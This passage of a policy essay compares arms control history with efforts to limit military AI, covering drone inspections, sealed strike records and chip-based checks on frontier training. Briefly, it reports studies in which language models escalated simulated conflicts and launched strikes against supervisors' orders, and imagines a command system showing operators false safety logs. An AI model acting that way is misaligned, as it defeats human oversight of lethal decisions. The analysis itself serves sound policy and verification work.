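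Superintelligence and military drones differ mainly in who suffers when something goes wrong. A superintelligence that escaped control could destroy the state that built it. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle is catastrophic for the people inside, but it doesn't threaten the survival of the army that sent it. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the shared cost *c* is small for drones, while the military gain is immediate. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. They would handle military drones in separate agreements.

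Restraint is still possible in a prisoner's dilemma over drones, because rivals play it many times. Suppose each side restrains itself until the other cheats, and both race from then on. In the second table, a state that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. It gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the victim must notice the breach, which is difficult when the breach is a software setting, and an army that is losing a war cares little about the next round.

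Nuclear launch authority is a third game. Neither side would gain by copying the other's automation, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does and requires no trust. This helps explain why Presidents Biden and Xi could agree in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, when they could agree on little else.

The calculation could change for a government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could order a reply. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help ensure retaliation in that case, and Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Russia, which is not a party to the Lima statement, could come to see itself as such a state. So could China, if it believed American AI was about to find its submarines and mobile missiles. A race for superintelligence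 could therefore give a government a new reason to automate its nuclear forces.

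## What does the history of arms control show about keeping such promises?

Great powers have kept some promises to limit weapons for decades, broken others in secret, and openly left several once the limits no longer suited them. Such promises are also rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because the inspections that would show a state is keeping its word may also show a rival how to attack it.

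### How inspection can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the shortage of arms control agreements, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch almost any breach.

In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the watched state keeps the deal if

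[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before anyone can react, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides, which the watcher can offer as a reward and take away from a side that cheats. *G* is the gain from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying to get them.

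Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If one attempt in five succeeds, the watcher needs to detect about 38 percent of the attempts that fail. If three in ten succeed, the figure rises to about 71 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer watching.

Spies and satellites can sometimes check whether a state is keeping its promise without that state's help. When they can't, the state has to admit inspectors, who will also see things unrelated to the agreement. If they learn too much about its bases and defences, the other government may prefer to attack or build up its own forces. For example, if one government needs a detection rate of 71 percent, but anything above 60 percent would expose gaps in the other's air defences, no level of inspection satisfies both and the arms race continues.

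Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. A state that immediately detected the other's breach could respond as well as if there had been no treaty. This finding is more hopeful than Powell's model of the commitment problem, in which power shifts even if nobody cheats. But it assumes that years of restraint don't slow the response, and an army that had disbanded its AI teams might take a long time to rebuild them.

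Their clearest evidence comes from Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The US government took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to its decision to invade in 2003.

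Governments can also exaggerate the danger that inspections pose to military secrets. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect such secrets. A state that refuses inspectors may be hiding a weapon, a real weakness, or just embarrassing mismanagement.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Political scientists have since asked why the conflict between checking and security is worse for some weapons than for others. They point to two properties of the technology. If outsiders can easily tell military uses from civilian ones, they need less access to detect cheating. If armies and businesses use the technology for only a few purposes, inspectors learn little about anything else. Classifying 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, gave 29 cases with roughly this pattern:

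| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits with little dispute over civilian rockets | Warships, aircraft, tanks: limits checked by spying or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: limits with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: almost no limits |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors need close access to check how it is used. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or ships, which helps explain why so many states accepted inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

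Arms control in space became harder as spacecraft gained more uses. Early satellites had few purposes, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, with no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the two governments discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. Those talks failed, as did two further rounds in the 1980s.

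Military AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons, but placing it there extends the pattern beyond its evidence. The classification left out technologies that only support other weapons, and just five of its 29 cases were both hard to tell apart and widely used. Those five are still a discouraging precedent, because the only agreement among them, the ban on biological weapons, has no inspectors.

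The history of missile limits suggests two ways to make such promises easier to check. In 1964 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze, but in 1972 they limited missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Another explanation is that military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped. The equivalents for AI would be better tools for checking and military systems deliberately built so that outsiders can tell them from civilian ones.

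### Battleships and missile defences

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal battleship tonnage, and Japan three-fifths as much as either. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this hardly mattered. The powers also discussed limits on aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspections because factories and conscripts could switch quickly to war. Britain opposed these, partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had, which its navy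 minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The limits on battleships held for over a decade, while navies competed to build smaller ships that the treaty left out. Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits from the end of 1936.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one. If one side could shoot down most of the other's missiles, the other would build more, or fear that it could no longer retaliate. Each side could check the limits by satellite because the defences needed very large radars. In 1983 the United States found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

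John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty to reduce arms, make the balance more stable and gain an advantage. A treaty with several purposes can attract more supporters, but a later government may care about only one of them. In December 2001 George W. Bush, who wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia was too poor to respond at once, though it abandoned another arms treaty the day after the American withdrawal took effect. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as his answer to American missile defences.

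### How inspectors told two missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not track them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but American officials later realised they could not accept this themselves, because it would let Soviet inspectors into their most secret factories.

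The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted missile, the SS-25. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway cars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how inspectors told the missiles apart. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the factory and watched its gates day and night, but they could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railway car large enough to hold an SS-20 and scan the missile inside it. The scan had to show a 20-centimetre difference in the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened.

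At missile bases, inspectors relied on another difference, since the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that they held a detector outside the canister and measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. An American team had measured both types in 1989 to provide a standard. If a reading differed from the standard by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

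These checks worked because inspectors could use them to answer a narrow question while learning little else. Even so, the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk caused a dispute, and the Soviets agreed to its use only after the Americans changed how it worked. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the scanner could still do what the two sides had agreed. *From the Archives* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute critical of arms control, calls the settlement an unapproved amendment that gave up American rights. But the Americans could still scan the missiles, and by the end of May 1991 both countries had destroyed all their declared missiles and each had made 60 short-notice inspections.

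The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. A dispute over another pair of similar missiles later helped to end the treaty itself. The United States accused Russia of testing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, beyond 500 kilometres, which Russia denied. An American expert cited by The Moscow Times (2017) thought it was a longer-range version of a permitted missile and probably looked the same. A Russian expert, Pavel Podvig, doubted that Moscow had deliberately broken the treaty. According to *The Moratorium That Was None*, American officials raised the issue with Russia more than 30 times from 2013 onwards. The United States left the treaty in 2019, partly because China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of missiles of the kind it banned.

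Those six years of complaints support a different criticism of arms control, that detecting a breach is easier than acting on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the process. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a detected breach brings punishment. But a real government may doubt the evidence, have allies who want to keep the treaty, and lack a good way to punish the breach.

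### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing or possessing biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

The United States lost little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, in part because they seemed to add little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its own secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not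 force an inspection, and outsiders learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

A weapon that one government considers useless may appeal strongly to another. American restraint also did not necessarily reassure Soviet scientists. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. There were no inspectors on either side, so he had little reason to change his mind.

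### Rivals outside the treaty

The 1997 landmine treaty forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They report their own stocks, and other members can request a fact-finding mission. About 160 states belong, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade has almost stopped, so the treaty has achieved a good deal without the largest powers.

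The Mine Ban Treaty has done worse where members face a large power that never joined. Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in 2025 five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers could similarly lose the members that most fear those powers.

A rival's absence from the treaty also helped to end the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Inspectors could count the warheads on selected missiles. They could also use a neutron detector, of the kind described in *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018), to check that an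 object declared to be non-nuclear was not a warhead. Russia suspended its part in the inspections in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, and Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea" but never formally accepted (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American critics of the treaty argued that it left the United States with too few weapons to deter both Russia and China (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START*). China refused to join negotiations until the other two had cut their much larger arsenals.

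The limits kept some force after the treaty ended. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would stay within them as long as the United States did. But without inspections, each side has to rely on its own intelligence. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, warned that Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles if the United States began to expand its forces.

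On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi's published statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission may signal slightly more flexibility, or the statement may simply have been shorter.

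### Why some promises lasted

Arms control has the best record against secret cheating when compliance is easy to check. Spies could count battleships and satellites could find a radar, but the Soviet Union hid an entire biological weapons industry for years. Even good inspection cannot stop a government from leaving a treaty. Japan openly withdrew from the naval limits, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty.

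These departures had more to do with the balance of power. Japan wanted more than three-fifths, and the United States in 2001 no longer saw Russia as an equal. In 2019 and 2026 American officials were thinking about China as well as Russia. But parity doesn't require equal cuts. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because both had agreed to end at zero.

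Low military value only partly explains which weapons states agree to limit. It helps to explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons, and why many states without hostile neighbours could do without landmines. But admirals accepted limits on battleships in 1922, even though they prized them above any other weapon, because their rivals accepted limits too.

Arms control treaties can be legally easy to leave. The ABM Treaty, for example, required only six months' notice. The consequences of leaving depend mostly on how rivals react. Russia could do little when the United States withdrew in 2002, but either country could add warheads now, which gives both a reason to stay near the old limits.

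The treaties' overall effect is harder to judge. Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Sceptics reply that hostile governments limit only what they can do without. Nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the treaties, but the sceptics' view makes it hard to explain why the Soviet Union destroyed the SS-20, a modern missile it had spent years deploying, under American observation.

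### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drones and targeting software, which armies value highly, have no known equivalent of the 20 centimetres that identified an SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Researchers can study the inside of an AI model, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

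Software is also easy to copy. When the Soviet Union destroyed an SS-20 missile, that missile was gone, but a government could delete a forbidden AI model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy.

Speed may be a worse problem. A navy needed years to build a battleship, but an army might change a drone's targeting mode in minutes. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, this pushes λ towards 1. When λ equals 1, τ drops out of the formula, because the attempt succeeds before anyone can catch it. The deal then holds only if the gain from cheating is small or the later punishment is severe, and the other side can punish the change only if it eventually discovers it. Switching one drone gains little, but switching a whole fleet on the first day of a war could gain a lot.

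Fujimoto and Benz also mention that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the atomic bomb. The INF Treaty suggests that private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it looks. Soviet inspectors spent years outside the Hercules Corporation's rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and had the right to measure large vehicles as they left. But Hercules was working for the American government, while an AI company may have millions of customers and trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

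Negotiators could spend three years on a definition and find that the technology had changed. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people often overstate this problem, because armies adopt new technology much more slowly than companies invent it. That argument is fair for nuclear command, where officials are cautious, but less convincing for targeting software, given how quickly the Pentagon's Maven system has spread.

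The balance of power also makes an agreement on military AI difficult. The United States says it wants a lasting AI advantage over every adversary, and China may be as reluctant to accept limits on AI while it is behind as it has been with nuclear weapons. A deal between the two countries would also leave out Russia, much as New START left out China.

One response is to limit how states use AI rather than what AI they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to retaliate with gas. Japan did use gas against China, which could not retaliate in kind.

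A similar promise about AI might forbid attacks on another country's nuclear command networks, whether by a person or a program. Nobody would have to inspect any software. But the victim would learn of a breach only once the attack had begun, and might not know who was responsible.

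## Can anyone check that a military keeps humans in control?

A promise to keep humans in control concerns the moments before a weapon fires, when no inspector is present. Inspectors checking a missile limit can count the missiles, and the number will be much the same a month later. But *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) notes that the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be just a setting. An army could change that setting after the inspectors leave.

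In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), Scharre and Lamberth point out that updating a whole fleet's software is far easier than building more missiles. They expected inspections to remain a weak check until someone solved this problem.

Even if a drone's software never changes, inspectors can't tell from it whether the officer who approves a strike has thought about it. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift spends an average of less than 29 seconds on each, and the drone's code would be the same if the officer spent ten minutes on each.

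### Inspecting one drone

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how inspectors could check a weapon without seeing its whole design. For example, a government might promise that a large armed drone will never fire without a human decision. Separate programs run the drone's sensors, navigation, fuel, radio and weapons. That government and the one inspecting the drone could agree that inspectors may examine only the weapons unit and the parts that give it orders. The inspectors would assume that the parts they can't examine contain AI.

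The inspectors trace every connection into the weapons unit. The drone fails the inspection if the closed navigation computer can send a "fire" command. It passes if all commands go through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts "fire" only from the operator's radio link. The checkpoint may still let the navigation computer send target coordinates.

Before leaving, the inspectors compute a hash of the code, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the code and can't be used to work out the original. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, which one common method reduces to 64 characters. At the next visit, the inspectors compute the hash again and compare the two.

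Passing an inspection proves that a drone could not fire that day without a command from the operator's link. But a program at the ground station could send that command instead of a person, so inspectors would have to examine the station too. They also learn nothing about drones they didn't inspect, and an army could change the code between visits and restore it before the next one.

Mittelsteadt suggests two ways to watch for changes between visits. A device on the drone could keep broadcasting the hash, or a sensor could monitor the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run a program. In Pentagon-funded research, the second method detected inserted malware more than 99 percent of the time. But radar jamming, which is common on a battlefield, could disturb the readings.

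The inspection works better for drones that carry missiles than for small attack drones, which kill by flying into their targets. In these small drones, the navigation computer therefore carries out the attack, and the inspectors agreed not to open that computer. An operator could arm the warhead and let the software choose a target in the last stretch of the flight, as reportedly happened in Zaporizhzhia.

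Checking drones for special AI chips wouldn't settle whether humans control them either. Kallenborn thinks the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone can't act autonomously, but Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. A drone that does have the chip may still have a human operator.

Even this narrow inspection would show a rival how the drone receives its orders and recognises them as genuine, which could help the rival jam or forge them. Mittelsteadt accepts that more openness brings more cyber risk. He also expects many existing systems to need substantial redesign, because their parts are too interconnected to separate in this way.

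### Rules about what outsiders can see

Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that outsiders can see and an army can't quickly change, such as size, range and payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Inspectors would learn little beyond what the drones look like and what they can carry.

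The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But armies would have to give up all such vehicles, not just the autonomous ones. About 40 countries already had armed drones, and Altmann did not expect them to give these up any time soon. According to Kallenborn, both Russia and Ukraine had built and fielded more than a million drones by early 2025.

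Governments could instead regulate behaviour that others can observe. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of rules for how uncrewed warships act near other ships. Other navies could see whether a vessel followed the rules without having to read its code. But the rules would also reveal how the vessel was likely to react. A rival that knew an uncrewed ship had to turn away at a certain distance could force it to change course by approaching it.

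A drone's behaviour in battle can also reveal that it is autonomous. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions faster than a human could manage, or for hundreds of drones adapting together to events. The best evidence might be a wreck with no means of receiving commands, like the V2U drones that Ukrainian analysts examined. Investigators don't need the suspected state's cooperation for any of this, but that state may have encrypted the drone's data or built the drone to destroy itself. A government that publishes its evidence may also reveal what its own sensors can detect.

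### A sealed record of every strike

Altmann considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack autonomously. He would check afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack, using a method that Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, first proposed for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that supports a ban. It would work as follows:

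1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The drone records when it fires.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores a hash of the station's record with the time of the command. It sends both to a second glass box on the drone.
3. An international organisation regularly collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
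4. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of the records and checks that they match the hashes.

The recorded times must also show that the command came before the shot. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be small.

Random checks could catch even fairly rare cheating. Suppose an army lets 2 percent of its strikes run without a person, and the organisation examines 100 strikes chosen at random from many thousands. The sample would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one autonomous strike. But this works only if the list includes every strike. An unregistered drone would leave no hash, so investigators would need a witness, a wreck or some other reason to suspect it.

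A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the strike, but the record could have been false from the start. An army could stage a scene for the camera, and the hash would still match. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Altmann wants researchers to systematically study possible ways of cheating.

Inspectors would learn more about human judgement from the records than from the code, because the records would show what the operator saw and for how long. Gubrud and Altmann would also require commanders to hold fire unless they could tell fighters from civilians without relying on the software's assessment. The Israeli officers who described spending about 20 seconds on each target that software had marked would probably have failed to meet that requirement.

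The Pentagon's directive is easier to inspect but requires less. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how the directive turns human control into design requirements. Engineers can test whether a weapon meets these requirements, but it could pass even if nobody looked at the target. Records could show whether someone looked, though not what they were thinking. The records would cover only uncrewed weapons, so they would leave out a pilot who bombed a target chosen by software.

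Gubrud and Altmann say a stolen database of hashes would give an enemy no useful intelligence. But the times stored with them would show when an army attacked and how often. The full records would also reveal the quality of its sensors, its tactics and its mistakes. An army that had killed civilians by accident might refuse to hand over a record even if a person had made the decision to attack.

Jamming is probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The scheme depends on a working link between the drone and its operator, so an army would have to call off any strike if it lost the link. Russia built drones like the V2U largely because it kept losing these links.

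### Shared tests and demonstrations

The press article *MAD problem* suggests that the United States and China could agree on how to test AI models for dangerous behaviour without exchanging the results. Perry World House adds that companies' testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. Such an agreement would expose almost no secrets, but each government would have to take the other's word that it had run the tests or acted on the results.

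Fujimoto and Benz therefore want several countries to verify military AI together, after agreeing which parts of a system to share. These could include its code, training data, logs and weights, which are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A rival with the weights could run the model itself, and might learn from the training data what an army's spies had collected. Test results would also reveal where a system fails. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, quoted in *MAD problem*, notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from information important for developing AI. Even talks can give secrets away, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises Washington to work closely with AI companies to prevent this.

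A shared test might resemble the experiments that Fujimoto and Benz cite. In 2024, researchers had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries, and all five tended to escalate conflicts. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are now out of date, and models may behave differently in a real crisis. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

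A government could also demonstrate its weapons to foreign officers, who would watch a drone wait for approval and stop on command. Altmann recommends letting observers attend exercises, as European states already do for conventional forces. The host would reveal something about the weapon's speed and tactics, but it could choose what to show. The demonstration would show that the army can keep a person in control, but not whether it would do so during a war.

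### Nuclear command

Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on its other uses. Stokes (2025) suggests that the United States and China invite other nuclear powers to join their Lima statement, since Britain and France have already made similar ones. He also wants officials to work out how to implement and verify the statement. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) likewise proposes that experts from both countries define what the Lima promise would mean in practice.

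Human control is especially difficult to verify. Scharre and Lamberth use nuclear command as their example of a restriction that an adversary probably could not observe. To prove that launching a missile requires a human decision, a government might have to reveal who can give the order, how it is sent and how long that takes, which is information an enemy planning a first strike would want.

More modestly, a government could publish its rule for human control without opening the system to inspection. It could state, for example, that a launch requires two people to physically operate equipment with no network connection. Rivals could compare this claim with their own intelligence, but they would still have no proof.

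Like the Lima statement, such a rule would still let software supply the information leaders use to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI systems would leave room for that kind of disobedience. They also imagine a command system that shows its operators orderly logs of safety checks while its actual reasoning does not follow those checks and favours a strike. The person still making the final decision would then be relying on false information.

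Because of such dangers, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist its adversaries keep humans in control. A government may have little trust in a rival's officers but still prefer them to an unsupervised machine. Both sides therefore have an interest in a promise to keep humans in control, even though neither can check that the other is keeping it.

### Measures that need no verification

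Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements operate without any oversight, an arrangement it considers fragile. Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic, and point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But armies could give up those weapons much more easily than they could give up drones.

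Confidence-building measures largely avoid the verification problem because they don't limit weapons. Lonergan places the US–China incident channel and dialogue in this category rather than in arms control. In her account, both governments want the military advantages of AI, from better intelligence to faster decisions, but worry that it could lead to miscalculation between nuclear powers, even if no machine ever controls a launch. The channel and dialogue address this worry by making each side easier for the other to understand and reach. Lonergan would therefore judge them by whether they reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation, and she looks to the Cold War for evidence.

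The best-known Cold War example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders could take many hours to arrive, and the governments set up a direct link the next year. The Watch describes how the United States used it in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken as hostile. The two countries kept using it through the 1980s, and a successor still connects them.

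The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger, that of American and Soviet warships shadowing each other at close range. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks, and the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. Serious incidents became less common. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the two fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean without fighting. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation, and in 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

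These rules were partly self-enforcing, because a captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance. CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, but saw promise in verifiable ones based on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft. It recommended amending US–China agreements to address uncrewed systems. A captain could tell whether an uncrewed boat came too close, but not whether a person was steering it.

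The Cold War examples may not apply well to China. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the American and Soviet governments made their agreements while relations were improving and their forces were roughly balanced. Their ships and aircraft also met all over the world, whereas the worrying encounters with China mostly happen near territory that China holds or claims. Beijing therefore has less to gain from making those encounters safer.

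China has also repeatedly refused to talk when tensions were high. It cut off direct military dialogue in 2022, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, expect little practical effect from the new military channels the two countries announced in November 2025. As the title suggests, safety measures may encourage risky behaviour, and Beijing may prefer American crews near its coast to feel less safe.

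American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from that agreement. They find that dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides consider the talks useful. Even these meetings stopped in 2022, but they resumed in 2024.

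The main objection to all such measures is that they do not limit military capabilities. The Soviet navy kept growing after 1972, and an incident channel would not remove any autonomous drones. A government could also use talks to look responsible while building whatever weapons it wants. This is a good reason not to count the channel as restraint, but a weaker reason to reject it, since an accidental war could start whether or not the two countries agree to limit their weapons.

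AI may make accidents harder to explain than accidents at sea were. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a government might be unable to explain convincingly why its system failed, or to promise that the failure would not happen again. Sealed strike records could help before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the records' hashes and confirm that a recording was authentic. The recording could then show what the operator had ordered, even if nobody could yet explain what the software did.

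## Can limits on building advanced AI be checked?

Limits on building advanced AI should be easier to check than human control of weapons, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors with access to a large data centre could already count its chips, but proving what the chips have been doing would need equipment that nobody has finished building. Training at a small hidden site or with a new algorithm might also escape every known check.

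### Why the proposals focus on chips

Progress in AI comes from data, algorithms and compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy in seconds, chips have to be manufactured. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it and governments can measure it.

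Few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that three companies make the fast memory. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore track almost every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. This will get harder as China builds its own supply chain.

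Treaty writers limit the number of calculations used to train a model. They would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

### Checking a declared data centre

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), a state has to show both that its declared work follows the rules and that it isn't doing any large-scale work it hasn't declared.

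*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would first visit each data centre to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. Governments could begin this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal. A chip that responds within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server, because the signal has to travel there and back and can't go faster than light. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place.

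Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to know what they are used for. The owner would log every job, and inspectors would check whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. At the chip speeds they assume, a run of that size would take one H100, the Nvidia chip that these proposals use as a unit, about 280,000 hours. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish it in 28 hours. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its owner would have to account for more than 96 percent of them to show that no such run took place.

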